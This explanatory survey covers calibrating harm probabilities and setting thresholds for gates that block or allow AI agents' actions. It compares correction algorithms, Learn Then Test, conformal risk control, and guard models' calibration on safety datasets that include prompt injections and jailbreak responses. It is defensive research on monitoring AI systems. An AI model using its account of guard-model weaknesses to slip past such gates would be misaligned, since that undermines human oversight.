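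They then drew 500 random loss functions for users choosing among three actions and compared each user's predicted loss with the actual loss. The new algorithm reduced the average and worst gaps more than Dirichlet calibration did. The actual losses fell only slightly. Accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points, which fits the proof that the corrections do not increase squared error.

ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, was a harder test. The experiment used standard pretrained networks, with 40,000 labelled images for the correction and 10,000 for testing. The algorithm narrowed the gap for 10 to 1,000 categories, but with 1,000 it helped less, took more rounds and overfitted more easily. Dirichlet calibration deteriorated much faster as the number of categories grew. Corrections learned on clean images also lowered losses and made loss estimates more accurate on artificially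 corrupted images.

These results are stronger evidence that the method makes losses predictable than that it improves decisions. Random loss functions also differ from a safety system's, where one kind of mistake is far worse than the rest and the threshold is low.

Later tests gave broadly consistent results. Du and colleagues ran a version of the correction on both datasets, with ten actions on ImageNet, and found that it lowered users' actual losses. Hegazy and colleagues tested a related method that repeatedly corrects a user's expected payoff within ranges of that payoff, and it performed about as well as common calibration methods. This method scales better to many classes, but its guarantee is weaker. Users can tell when their payoff will be poor, but the method does not ensure that they choose the best action.

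### Better accuracy, worse decisions

Squared error falls in every round, but the loss from decisions may not fall. Du and colleagues show this with two models of nearly equal accuracy. In a version of their example, half the cases are never harmful and half always are, and the system blocks a case when its predicted risk is above 50%.

| | Harmless cases | Harmful cases | Squared error | Wrong decisions |
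|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 45%, allow | 35%, allow | 0.3125 | 50% |
| Model 2 | 55%, block | 45%, allow | 0.3025 | 100% |
| Model 1, updated | 55%, block | 45%, allow | 0.3025 | 100% |

The update comes from Reconcile, a 2023 algorithm for settling disagreements between models. It finds the cases where the two models' predictions differ substantially, which in this example is all of them. The actual rate of harm is 50%. Model 2 predicts 50% on average and model 1 predicts 40%, so Reconcile adds 10 percentage points to model 1's predictions. The models now agree and model 1's predictions are more accurate, but acting on them leads to twice as many wrong decisions as before.

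Correcting model 1 on held-out data would begin with the same shift, because model 1 allows everything and its predictions are 10 points too low. Stopping there would be worse than leaving the model alone, because the shifted model would block only harmless cases and allow all the harmful ones. But the correction then sorts the cases again by their new actions and changes the predictions to match how often harm occurs in each group, which is 0% for the blocked cases and 100% for the allowed ones.

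Even running the process to the end can increase the loss. Consider another gate with the usual losses and 10,000 actions:

| Actions | Actual rate of harm | Original prediction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9% | 1%, allow | 9%, block |
| 1,000 | 0% | 4%, allow | 5.33%, block |
| 8,000 | 20% | 20%, block | 19.33%, block |
| Total loss | | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The corrected predictions have a lower squared error and are unbiased for the only choice the gate now makes, yet the gate loses 200 more. The first round of correction raised the predicted risk of the harmless actions above the threshold, which grouped them with 8,000 others. Correcting the average of such a large group took only a small shift, so the harmless actions stayed blocked.

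The remedy is to group cases by both the original gate's choice and the corrected gate's choice. In the example, the harmless actions would then have their own group after the first round, and the second round would reduce their prediction to 0%. The gate would allow them again and lose 9,000. As in the earlier comparison with an engineer's rule, predictions that are unbiased for each combination of old and new choices ensure that the new gate cannot lose more than the old one. This method needs more labelled data because four averages have to be right instead of two.

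Du and colleagues use this idea in their repair for pairs of models, which they call ReDCal:

1. Find a set of cases where one model chooses one action, the other chooses another, and at least one model predicts a substantial difference in loss between the two.
2. Compare both models with the outcomes in that set, and shift the predictions of the one whose estimate of the difference is further off.
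3. Within that set only, correct the shifted model until its predictions are unbiased for each action it now chooses.

Before the shift, the model chose a single action for the whole set, so by the argument above its new choices can increase the loss by at most a small tolerance. Du and colleagues prove that the process ends with both models more accurate and few substantial disagreements about actions.

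Models that are corrected separately can still recommend different actions. Du and colleagues construct two models that are each unbiased for their own decisions but disagree on the action in almost half of all cases. Models that agree can also both be wrong. In the earlier example, ReDCal would change model 2's prediction for the harmless cases to 0%, and both models would then allow everything, including the harmful half.

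On ImageNet, ReDCal lowered decision losses more than Reconcile did, but reduced squared error less. Correcting each model for its own decisions and then running ReDCal lowered decision losses more than the correction alone. On the skin-lesion images, Reconcile sometimes increased the average loss on test data.

### Correction in a live system

The held-out cases also have to resemble the ones that reach the decision. In *Lost in the Funnel*, Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found a large discrepancy at Microsoft Ads, where a model estimates the probability that an advertisement is relevant to a search. Filters then remove some advertisements, and the rest enter an auction that uses the model's scores. Relevance labels exist whether or not anyone sees the advertisement, so the researchers could check the scores at each stage.

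In two regions, the same model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 1.6 and 1.9 percentage points before filtering and about 8 points after. Most of the error arose because the advertisements that passed the filters were less relevant than others with similar scores, so no correction fitted to the model's full output could have removed it.

The researchers fitted an order-preserving correction to about 500,000 labelled candidates that had reached the auction stage in an earlier week, then ran a 20-day randomized trial on 5% of searches in each region. The ECE before the auction fell by 60% in one region and 71% in the other. The system showed 3.1% fewer advertisements in the first region and 9.2% fewer in the second, people clicked on them more often, and revenue did not change significantly. This is stronger evidence about decisions than the image experiments provide, because the corrected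 scores changed what a working system did. However, the correction targeted calibration in general rather than the average for each action.

Somani and colleagues advise refitting the correction periodically, because the correction changes which candidates get through. They cite earlier work showing that repeated correction on the winners of an auction can cycle. The held-out method cannot cycle, because every round uses the same cases and lowers their squared error. A gate has no such fixed set of cases if its agent keeps changing what it proposes.

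### Predictions made in sequence

The online algorithm of Noarov and colleagues does not require future cases to resemble past ones. It corrects itself as outcomes arrive, and its guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses each outcome with full knowledge of the past. The adversary may know how likely the algorithm is to make each prediction, but not which one it will draw.

The developer first lists the *events* for which the predictions should be unbiased. An event can depend on the prediction, the history and anything known about the case. For the gate, the two basic events are "the gate allows" and "the gate blocks". The algorithm keeps two running totals for each, one for how much the predictions have been too high and one for how much they have been too low. Each round then works as follows:

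1. Give each total a weight, with more weight on those that have grown large.
2. Choose a probability for each possible prediction, so that the weighted sum of the totals will not rise on average by more than a tiny amount, whatever the outcome.
3. Draw a prediction, observe the outcome and update the totals.

Step 2 is a small game against an opponent who picks the outcome. Suppose the gate has predicted too little harm among allowed actions and too much among blocked actions, and the totals of these errors have weights 0.6 and 0.4. If the gate predicts just under 5%, it allows the action, and the first total rises by 0.95 if harm follows. If it predicts exactly 5%, it blocks the action, and the second total falls by 0.95 if the action turns out to be harmful. The gate can balance the two by predicting just under 5% with probability 0.4 and exactly 5% with probability 0.6. The expected change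 in the weighted sum is then 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.95 − 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0. If the action is harmless, the first total falls by 0.05 or the second rises by 0.05, so the expected change is again 0.

A solution always exists. If the gate knew the probability of harm in advance, it could predict that number and no total would rise on average. The minimax theorem from game theory implies that the gate can do equally well by moving first, provided it may randomize. Since the weights favor the largest totals, keeping the weighted sum small keeps every individual total small. Noarov and colleagues prove that, apart from constant factors, the expected total bias for an event *E* is at most

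$$\ln(2d|\mathcal{E}|T)+\sqrt{n_E\,\ln(2d|\mathcal{E}|T)}$$

where *d* is the number of predicted quantities, |𝓔| the number of events, *T* the number of rounds and *n<sub>E</sub>* the number of rounds in which *E* occurs. The average bias therefore shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of *n<sub>E</sub>*. Earlier bounds for similar problems depended on *T* instead, which made them useless for events that occur in only a small share of rounds.

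The bound can still take many rounds to become useful. With the constants set to 1, the bound after 10,000 rounds is about 3.5 percentage points for 9,000 allowed actions and 11 points for 1,000 blocked ones, which is little help with a 5% threshold. After a million rounds with the same proportions, the bounds are about 0.4 and 1.2 points. The actual bias may be much smaller, but a developer who relies on the theorem alone needs a gate that handles many actions.

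In the example, the gate also chose its prediction without using the proposed action. With only two events, the algorithm can meet its guarantee by tossing a weighted coin to choose between predictions near the threshold. Adding events that depend on the case forces it to use more information. If there were one event for each combination of the gate's original three predictions and its two actions, the new predictions would have to be correct on average within groups A, B and C. Noarov and colleagues show that suitable events can also make the new predictions at least about as accurate, in squared error, as every model on a given list.

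The computing time per round grows only polynomially with the number of events. If no two events can occur together, as with "allow" and "block", this time also barely increases as the rounds go on. In the version of their paper published in 2025, Noarov and colleagues add the first efficient online multicalibration method whose total calibration error grows no faster than *T*<sup>2/3</sup>.

Other researchers have extended the approach. *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (2025) uses the same algorithm for decision makers who must also stay within limits over time, such as a cap on total cost. It adds events for the rounds in which the predictions imply that an action would break a limit. *Improved Multi-Dimensional Forecasting for Swap Regret* (2026) gives forecasting algorithms that simultaneously limit swap regret for all users with a given number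 of actions, so the developer doesn't have to list the users' losses.

All of these online methods learn from outcomes. Roth's lecture slides, *Task Specific Uncertainty Quantification*, describe each round as observing the case, making a prediction and then observing the outcome. If a gate blocks an action, we usually can't observe whether that action would have done harm, so the method can't update the totals for blocked actions. The held-out method also needs outcome labels, both for actions the gate would block and for those it would allow.

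## Setting a threshold with a tested error rate

A developer can also leave the predicted risks uncorrected and use them only to rank cases from safest to most dangerous, so a score of 0.3 doesn't have to mean a 30% risk. The developer sets a *risk budget*, the highest acceptable false omission rate, and uses held-out data to find a threshold that keeps the rate within this budget. With a budget of 5%, at most 5% of the actions the gate allows may be harmful.

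*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026) gives a rough argument against trying many thresholds on the held-out data and keeping the most permissive one whose observed error rate is within the budget. The search ends where the observed rate just meets the budget, so the true rate is close to the budget and exceeds it about half the time.

### Learn Then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each threshold as a hypothesis to test. For a gate, the procedure is:

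1. List the thresholds in a fixed order, strictest first, without looking at the held-out outcomes. Leave out any that allow too few cases to pass the test.
2. At the first threshold, count the held-out cases that the gate would allow (*N*) and the harmful ones among them (*K*).
3. Calculate the probability of finding *K* or fewer harmful cases if the true rate were exactly the budget *α*.
4. If this probability is at or below a chosen error level, such as 10%, certify the threshold and test the next one. Otherwise stop.
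5. Use the most permissive certified threshold. If there is none, take the fallback action in every case.

The probability in step 3 comes from the binomial distribution:

$$p=\sum_{k=0}^{K}\binom{N}{k}\alpha^k(1-\alpha)^{N-k}$$

Suppose the developer of the original gate has 1,000 labelled actions, and the rates of harm in this sample happen to match the true rates. The budget is 5% and the error level is 10%.

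| Threshold | Groups allowed | Actions allowed | Harmful | Chance of so few harms at a true rate of 5% | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | A | 600 | 6 | under 0.001% | certified |
| 5% | A and B | 900 | 30 | 1% | certified |
| 50% | A, B and C | 1,000 | 48 | 42% | stop |

The gate therefore allows groups A and B. The observed rate over all 1,000 actions is 4.8%, so a rule that only checked whether the observed rate was below 5% would have allowed everything. Allowing everything fails the test, because a gate with a true rate of 5% would show an observed rate of 4.8% or lower 42% of the time.

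Stopping at the first failure keeps the chance of certifying a threshold whose true rate exceeds the budget to at most 10%, however many thresholds are on the list. The procedure can't certify any such threshold without first certifying the earliest one in the order, and the chance of that is at most 10%. If the developer tested 200 thresholds without a fixed order, the simplest safe correction would be to require a probability below 0.05% for each, which takes much stronger evidence.

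The 10% refers to chance variation in the held-out sample. If many developers each collected their own sample and followed the procedure, at most about one in ten would end up with a threshold whose true rate is over the budget. This holds however poor the model is, but if the model ranks cases badly, usually no threshold passes.

### Commercial models with "calibrated probabilities"

Messoudi and Mansar compared tested thresholds with simpler ones, using models that companies sell for automated decisions. The best known of these models is Jev, which the startup TypeSafe released in September 2026. TypeSafe's founder, Almeida (2026), wrote in *Introducing System One Models and Jev* that all its answers come with "calibrated probabilities and confidence scores". AI Engineer's conference profile, *Jev CEO* (2026), says the training goal is for answers that Jev gives an 80% probability to be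 correct about 80% of the time.

The study used six datasets. In four of them the model decides whether to allow or block something. In the other two it decides whether to discard a retrieved document, and the costly mistake is to throw away a relevant one. (A prompt injection is text that smuggles instructions into an AI system's input.)

| Dataset | Case to catch | Share of test cases | Held-out cases | Jev's ECE |
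|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | harmful prompt | 44% | 849 | 0.034 |
| Aegis | harmful prompt | 67% | 579 | 0.183 |
| S-Labs | prompt injection | 50% | 1,051 | 0.185 |
| ATBench | unsafe run by an AI agent | 48% | 250 | 0.076 |
| SciDocs | relevant document | 51% | 1,000 | 0.290 |
| StackOverflow | relevant document | 50% | 1,000 | 0.099 |

On WildGuardMix, Jev's probabilities come close to what Almeida promised, but on SciDocs they are off by 29 percentage points on average. In larger tests, calibration was also good on average but varied between datasets. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) measured an ECE of 0.028 over about 280,000 answers from 22 datasets, but the ECE was 0.03 or lower on only 11 of them. TypeSafe publishes no results on public benchmarks, according to *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an audit of early research on such models.

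Molas (2026) argues in *Jev can't be calibrated* that no developer could keep a promise of calibration for every customer. Two companies may define spam the same way but receive different mail. Jev gives both the same probability for the same message, so it may be calibrated for one company and not for the other.

Messoudi and Mansar also tested three commercial rivals: GPT-6-Luna from OpenAI, Span-01 from Respan and Solar-Decide from Upstage. They added a small open model, Kev, both as released and after fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples. Their baselines were a logistic regression fitted to each dataset, the guard model Qwen3Guard on the first three datasets, and a commercial document ranker on the last two. This made 47 combinations of model and dataset.

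For each combination, they set a budget of 5%, 10%, 15%, 20%, 40% or 50% and chose the threshold in three ways. The *naive* threshold equals the budget, which would be safe if the probabilities were calibrated. The *empirical* threshold is the most permissive one whose observed rate on the held-out cases is within the budget. The *tested* threshold comes from Learn Then Test with an error level of 10%. The table shows how often the false omission rate on separate test data exceeded the budget. It includes only settings where the method gave a threshold and the model let at least one case through.

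| Budget | Naive | Empirical | Tested | Settings with a tested threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23 of 34 | 19 of 23 | 0 of 10 | 21.3% |
| 10% | 22 of 38 | 18 of 30 | 1 of 20 | 42.6% |
| 15% | 23 of 41 | 20 of 32 | 1 of 24 | 51.1% |
| 20% | 20 of 43 | 19 of 34 | 3 of 29 | 61.7% |
| 40% | 13 of 47 | 20 of 44 | 4 of 34 | 72.3% |
| 50% | 4 of 47 | 12 of 46 | 3 of 36 | 76.6% |
| All | 42.0% | 51.7% | 7.8% | 54.3% |

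The empirical thresholds failed most often, but usually by a small margin. Their average excess over the budget was 1.2 percentage points, counting settings within the budget as zero, compared with 7.1 for naive thresholds and 0.1 for tested ones. With a naive threshold and a 15% budget on Aegis, 60.9% of the prompts that Span-01 allowed were harmful, only slightly less than the 67% in the whole dataset.

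The 7.8% makes tested thresholds look somewhat better than they are, because it leaves out the 129 settings in which no threshold passed, and those were probably the hardest. As a share of all 282 settings, the failures were 37% for naive thresholds, 38% for empirical ones and 4% for tested ones, which is still a large difference. Some failures must also be due to chance, because the test sets were small and a threshold whose true error rate was exactly at the budget would seem to exceed it about half the time.

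In Brom and Weigang's experiments, models answered questions such as what a user wants from a voice assistant. A gate acted on confident answers and passed the rest to a person, and the answers it acted on had to meet a minimum accuracy. The researchers avoided the problem of small test sets by treating a set of labelled cases as the whole population and repeatedly drawing held-out samples from it, so they knew the true accuracy at every threshold. Thresholds based on observed accuracy gave true accuracy below the minimum in clearly more than 5% of draws in 147 of 190 comparisons. Learn Then Test, with an error level of 5%, did so in none of the comparisons.

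The main drawback of testing is that it often certifies no threshold. With a 5% budget, Messoudi and Mansar's procedure sent every case to the fallback action in almost four out of five settings, partly because strict budgets need more held-out cases. Better ranking makes a certified threshold more likely. Across all budgets, Kev had one in 13 of 36 settings as released and in 31 of 36 after fine-tuning.

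### Thresholds that block too much

A naive threshold can also be stricter than the budget requires. On WildGuardMix with a 15% budget, Jev's naive threshold allowed 68.7% of the harmless prompts, and 3.3% of everything it allowed was harmful. The tested threshold allowed 96.8% of the harmless prompts, and 12.8% of everything it allowed was harmful. The naive threshold would be too strict even with perfect probabilities, because the budget limits only the average risk of the allowed prompts. If each allowed prompt has a risk below 15%, the average is usually well below 15%.

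The reported percentages imply that the tested threshold let through about 189 more prompts than the stricter, naive one, and that about 56 of them, or 30%, were harmful. Letting these prompts through is better overall only if allowing a harmful prompt is less than about 2.4 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. For most safety systems it is much worse than that, so the "needlessly strict" threshold would have been the better choice.

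Scores that are too high make a naive threshold even stricter. On S-Labs, the released version of Kev ranked prompts well, with an AUC of 0.944, but scored every test prompt at 15% or higher, so the naive threshold blocked them all. The empirical threshold allowed 88% of the harmless prompts at a rate of 14.6%.

The procedure found no tested threshold in that setting either, which must be because it tests thresholds in a fixed order. The empirical threshold for a 5% budget had an observed rate of at most 5% on the held-out prompts and let most harmless prompts through. It would easily have passed the test for a 15% budget, so the procedure must have stopped at a stricter threshold before reaching it. Two harmful prompts among the 25 with the lowest scores would be enough to fail the 15% test.

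Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest starting from several points in the order and dividing the error level among them. Brom and Weigang tried keeping the most permissive threshold that passes, wherever it is in the order, using a slightly different test based on Bayes' rule. In 128 of the 190 comparisons, the gate then acted on more cases on average than with Learn Then Test, and it never acted on fewer on average. This version has no guarantee, but it clearly exceeded the 5% error level only once, at 5.5%.

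### Tested thresholds and unbiased probabilities

Both approaches need labelled held-out cases. A tested threshold comes with a stated level of confidence for the developer's sample. Correcting the predictions until they satisfy decision-conditioned unbiasedness only estimates the rate of harm among allowed cases, and the true rate may well be higher. A developer who must keep that rate within a limit needs the test, or at least a margin for error.

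Unbiased predictions, though, give the expected loss of both allowing and blocking, and they guarantee that the user wouldn't gain by blocking everything the gate allowed or allowing everything it blocked. A tested threshold provides roughly the half of this that concerns allowed actions. If the gate's budget is 5%, the same as its decision threshold, the average loss from allowing the certified actions is at most 20 × 0.05 = 1 per action, which is no worse than blocking them all. The certificate doesn't cover the blocked actions, so the user can't learn from it that blocking them was unnecessary.

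It also doesn't show whether the gate allows the right actions. The tested gate in the example above still allows group B and loses 7,000 over 10,000 actions, compared with 5,200 for the gate with corrected predictions. More data could make the tested gate worse. With 100,000 labelled actions and the same rates, the test would certify that 4.8% is below 5%, and the gate would allow everything and lose 9,600. A budget between 1% and 3.33% would lead to the right decisions, but the developer would need to know each group's rate of harm to choose it.

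If the loss from a harmful action falls from 20 to 10, the certificate remains true, because it concerns only how often harm occurs. The developer still has to decide whether 5% is the right budget, which can't be calculated from the losses alone. With calibrated predictions, raising the threshold to 10% is enough, but predictions that are unbiased only for the old decisions need another check. The corrected gate, which predicts 1%, 7.33% and 20%, would rightly start to allow group B but would predict 280 harms among the allowed actions when the actual number is 300.

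Brom and Weigang measured how well a threshold calculated from losses works. They expressed losses in human reviews and first assumed that a wrong action is as bad as ten reviews. For Jev, the calculated threshold gave a loss of 0.248 reviews per request, compared with 0.234 for the threshold with the lowest loss on held-out data. For an open model called Laya, whose probabilities were worse, the calculated threshold gave a loss of 0.99 before temperature scaling and 0.79 after.

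When a wrong action counted as much as 100 reviews, inaccurate probabilities did more damage. Laya's loss was 3.04 before the correction and 1.28 after it. Choosing the threshold directly from held-out losses also became unreliable, because the choice depended on a handful of errors. For a fine-tuned version of Laya, the threshold chosen that way gave a loss of 0.90 per request on new cases, compared with 0.59 for the calculated threshold.

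A developer can combine the methods by correcting the predictions, calculating the threshold from the losses, and testing only that threshold on fresh held-out data. If the threshold fails the test, the gate blocks everything until the developer has a better model or more evidence.

### Limiting an average loss

*Conformal risk control* is a related method that limits an average loss. It requires a loss that never rises as the threshold becomes stricter. One such loss is 1 when the gate allows a harmful action and 0 otherwise. Its average is the share of *all* proposed actions that are harmful and get through. The developer picks the most permissive threshold for which

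$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat{R}+\frac{B}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

where *n* is the number of held-out cases, *R̂* their average loss and *B* the largest possible loss. With this loss, the formula amounts to adding one imaginary harmful action that the gate allows. For the sample of 1,000, allowing groups A and B gives 31/1,001, or 3.1%, and allowing everything gives 49/1,001, or 4.9%. If the limit is 3.5%, the gate allows A and B. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that the expected loss on the next case is then within the limit.

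That expectation averages over held-out samples as well as future cases, so a developer with an unlucky sample can get a threshold whose risk is well over the limit, as long as other developers' thresholds are below it. Learn Then Test instead limits how often a developer gets a threshold whose risk is over the limit. Here, the expectation also counts harmful allowed actions as a share of all actions, while Learn Then Test counts them as a share of allowed actions. The stricter gate described earlier allowed 500 of 10,000 actions, and 110 of those were harmful, which is 1.1% of all actions but 22% of the allowed ones. With a 3.5% limit, the gate would meet the limit on the share of all actions but far exceed it on the share of allowed actions.

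The false omission rate can fall as the threshold becomes more permissive, because the additional cases may be safer than the ones already allowed. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), the original paper, shows that the guarantee can fail almost completely for losses that can either rise or fall as the threshold becomes more permissive. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to such losses when the choice of threshold is stable, meaning roughly that no single held-out case affects it much. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also develops finite-sample guarantees for these losses.

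### When new cases differ from the held-out ones

These guarantees assume that future cases resemble the held-out ones, and small differences can invalidate them. Brom and Weigang chose thresholds on a sample from a dataset and applied them to other items from it. One fine-tuned model was 97.5% accurate on the sample and 96.5% on the new items. Its tested thresholds were meant to ensure 99% accuracy among the answers it acted on, with failures in at most 5% of draws, but they failed in 30%. Learn Then Test is sensitive to such changes because it picks the most permissive threshold it can certify, which leaves little margin if the model does worse on new cases.

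Ordinary typing mistakes had a similar effect. Brom and Weigang chose thresholds on clean text for a 95% accuracy limit, then applied them to text with typing errors and related noise. Jev's overall accuracy fell by only 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points, but its thresholds broke the limit in 9 of 12 conditions, with failure rates between 13% and 81%. Thresholds from both Learn Then Test and the Bayesian version failed.

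Low calibration error did not ensure that a threshold would still work when the language changed. With a threshold chosen on English requests using the Bayesian version, Jev stayed within the 95% limit in only 8 of 51 other language settings, even though its expected calibration error (ECE) was at most 0.03 in all 51.

A change in the data can also undo decision-conditioned unbiasedness. In the earlier example, the gate predicts harm rates of 3% for group A and 4% for group B, when the actual rates are 1% and 8%. With 6,000 actions in A and 3,000 in B, it correctly predicts 300 harms among the actions it allows. If the agent's work changes so that A has 3,000 actions and B has 6,000, the gate predicts 330 harms, but 510 occur. The false omission rate rises from 3.33% to 5.67%, so a certificate for a 5% budget would fail too. Calibrated predictions of 1% and 8% would still be correct, because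 only the mix of actions has changed. They would also be wrong if the rate of harm within a group changed.

The online algorithm of Noarov and colleagues does not need the assumption, but it has to keep observing outcomes. Another option is to repeat the test regularly. Brom and Weigang simulated streams of cases that changed over time, and labelled a random 5% of the cases the gate acted on. When the change made the model worse, choosing and testing a new threshold in every time window kept the gate within its limit most often. They had also preregistered a claim that a system for deciding when to retrain the model would save costs, but the results did not support it.

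## How accurate AI systems' harm probabilities are

A gate that runs on a language model needs a number to compare with its threshold, but a language model normally produces text. Developers can get the number in four ways:

- They read the model's token probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment (token) that could come next. If the developer asks whether a command is harmful and the model gives "yes" 6% and "no" 54%, with the rest spread over other tokens, the predicted risk is 6/(6 + 54), or 10%.
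- They ask the model to state a probability.
- They ask the same question several times and count how often the answer is "harmful".
- They train a classifier that outputs a probability, either as a separate model or as a small addition that reads the language model's internal state.

These methods can disagree because they measure different things. A token probability depends on how the model phrases its answers as well as on the case. A stated probability is generated as text, and models generate a few round numbers most often. Repeated answers measure how much a model's answers vary, so a model that makes the same mistake every time appears certain. Five answers can give only six possible risk estimates, with none between 0% and 20%, which is too coarse for a 5% threshold.

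*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) compared two of the methods on one model, Qwen3.8-27B. The model was asked whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. By its token probabilities, the model rejected both statements in 196 of 480 pairs and accepted both in 4. By its stated probabilities, it rejected both in 10 pairs and accepted both in 47. The stated probabilities took only eight different values, and 70% of them were 5% or 95%. The gate's threshold would equal one of those two values.

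If a model reasons before it answers, its token probabilities may be of little use. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) tested a guard model that wrote out its reasoning before its verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. With scores like these, moving the threshold changes almost none of the verdicts.

### Ten models on the same content

In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) had six general-purpose models and four guard models decide whether to flag each of the same 1,400 or so items, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. Hu did not test the guard models on one of the benchmarks, which covers everyday morality. Most of the models are small open ones, several generations behind the best models of late 2026, so the results are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how well current systems perform.

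The table shows the five general-purpose models that Hu ranked. The last column follows from the two error rates.

| Model | Harmless items flagged | Harmful items missed | ECE | Harmful share of unflagged items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 27% | 8% | 0.168 | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 26% | 0.195 | 24% |
| Mistral-7B | 40% | 10% | 0.197 | 15% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10% | 54% | 0.127 | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 | 34% |

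OLMo has the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the five models, but it misses the most harm. The ECE here measures how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy, so a model that is often wrong can still have a low ECE if its confidence is low too.

This version of the ECE can also miss errors that matter to a gate, because predicted risks of 10% and 90% both count as 90% confidence in the model's answer. Suppose a model assigns a risk of 10% to 100 items, of which 20 are harmful, and a risk of 90% to another 100 items, all of which are harmful. Its answers are right 80% of the time in the first group and 100% in the second. The average is 90%, so the ECE is zero, even though the predicted risk is 10 percentage points too low in both groups.

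On average, the guard models flagged harmless content less often than the general-purpose models did. They were also better calibrated on benchmarks that did not overlap with their training data, with an average ECE of 0.13 compared with 0.205 for the general-purpose models. But Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%, partly because ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm.

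Hu also compared ways to get a probability from the six general-purpose models. Stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities for every model, but token probabilities better identified which answers were likely to be wrong. Agreement among five answers was a weaker guide to errors. Stated confidence is therefore the better method for a developer who wants to apply a threshold, while token probabilities are better for choosing cases for human review.

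Small changes to the prompt also affected the models' errors. Models answered "(A)" to flag an item and "(B)" to leave it. When Hu swapped the letters and tested four models on three benchmarks, the balance between false alarms and misses reversed in four of the twelve model-benchmark pairs.

### Temperature scaling

All six general-purpose models were overconfident, and Hu corrected this with temperature scaling. The method divides the log-odds of each prediction by a single number *T*, the temperature:

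$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{1}{T}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here *p* is the original predicted risk and *p′* the corrected one. The developer picks the *T* that makes the outcomes in held-out data most probable. A temperature above 1 pulls every prediction towards 50%, as in this example with *T* = 3:

| Original predicted risk | Corrected predicted risk |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4.4% |
| 1% | 17.8% |
| 50% | 50% |
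| 99% | 82.2% |

The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama, and the correction reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. It changed none of the flags, because the models flagged anything above 50% and the correction moved no prediction across that threshold.

After the same correction with *T* = 3, a gate with a 5% threshold would start to block an action with an original predicted risk of 1%, and would allow only actions with an original predicted risk below about 0.015%. With Llama's temperature of 9.0, the original predicted risk would have to be below about three in a trillion.

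Temperature scaling also can't correct a model's bias toward one answer. Llama flagged 92% of harmful items and 85% of harmless ones, so only about 52% of its flags were right. A high temperature brings its confidence closer to that figure, but the model still labels most harmless items harmful.

Hu fitted each temperature on half of the items and tested it on the other half. A temperature helps less when it is fitted on different data from the data it is applied to. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) fitted a temperature for each of nine guard models on a single small dataset and applied it to the other datasets. For prompts, WildGuard's average ECE fell only from 14.4% to 14.0%, and Llama Guard 3's stayed at 16.1%. For model responses, the average ECE of MD-Judge, which had been the best calibrated, rose from 11.4%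 to 14.5%.

### When real harm is rarer than in the test

Half of Hu's items are harmful, which keeps a model from scoring well by flagging everything. In most real systems harm is much rarer, so probabilities that are calibrated on a balanced test are far too high. The standard correction multiplies the odds of harm by the ratio of the real base odds to those in the test:

$$\frac{p_{\text{real}}}{1-p_{\text{real}}}=\frac{p_{\text{test}}}{1-p_{\text{test}}}\times\frac{\pi_{\text{real}}/(1-\pi_{\text{real}})}{\pi_{\text{test}}/(1-\pi_{\text{test}})}$$

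where *π* is the share of cases that are harmful. Suppose 1% of real cases are harmful, compared with 50% in the test. The odds shrink by a factor of 99, so a predicted risk of 50% becomes 1%, and 90% becomes 8.3%. The gate's 5% threshold corresponds to a risk of 84% on the balanced scale.

Developers need to correct overconfidence before they correct for the base rate. If an overconfident model gives a case a 99% probability of harm, the base-rate correction alone lowers this to 50%, and the gate blocks the case. If the developer first applies a temperature of 3, the 99% falls to 82.2%. The base-rate correction then lowers it to 4.5%, and the gate allows the case.

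The base rate also affects which model is best and whether using any model is better than using none. Suppose 1% of cases are harmful, and the error rates in the table above and the gate's losses still apply. Allowing every case would then lose an average of 0.20 per case. Acting on the models' flags would lose between 0.21 (Qwen and OLMo) and 0.86 (Llama), so all five models would be worse than no gate. OLMo would miss 54% of the harmful cases, even though only 0.6% of the cases it allowed would be harmful.

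The correction assumes that only the proportion of harmful cases changes, and that harmful and harmless cases look the same as in the test. This is doubtful for safety benchmarks. XSTest, one of Hu's seven benchmarks, includes harmless prompts designed to look dangerous, while most real harmless requests are easier to recognize. Models would probably raise fewer false alarms on real traffic than the table suggests, and a developer would need labelled cases from that traffic to find out how many fewer.

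### Calibration of guard models

Liu and colleagues tested the nine guard models on twelve datasets, some of prompts and some of responses. Even the best-calibrated guards had an average ECE above 10%, and several guards made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence. A guard's ECE could also vary widely between datasets. The original Llama Guard had an ECE of 9.0% on one set of prompts and 68.1% on another. On responses to jailbreak attacks, which are prompts written to get around safety rules, its ECE was 10.5% when the responses came from Llama 2 and 49.4% when they came from another model, Solar.

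One cause may be that guard models don't always classify the text the developer intends. Liu and colleagues replaced 200 responses with a blank space, so none contained anything harmful. On average, Llama Guard 3 gave the blank response a 62.9% probability of being safe after a safe prompt and 16.4% after an unsafe one.

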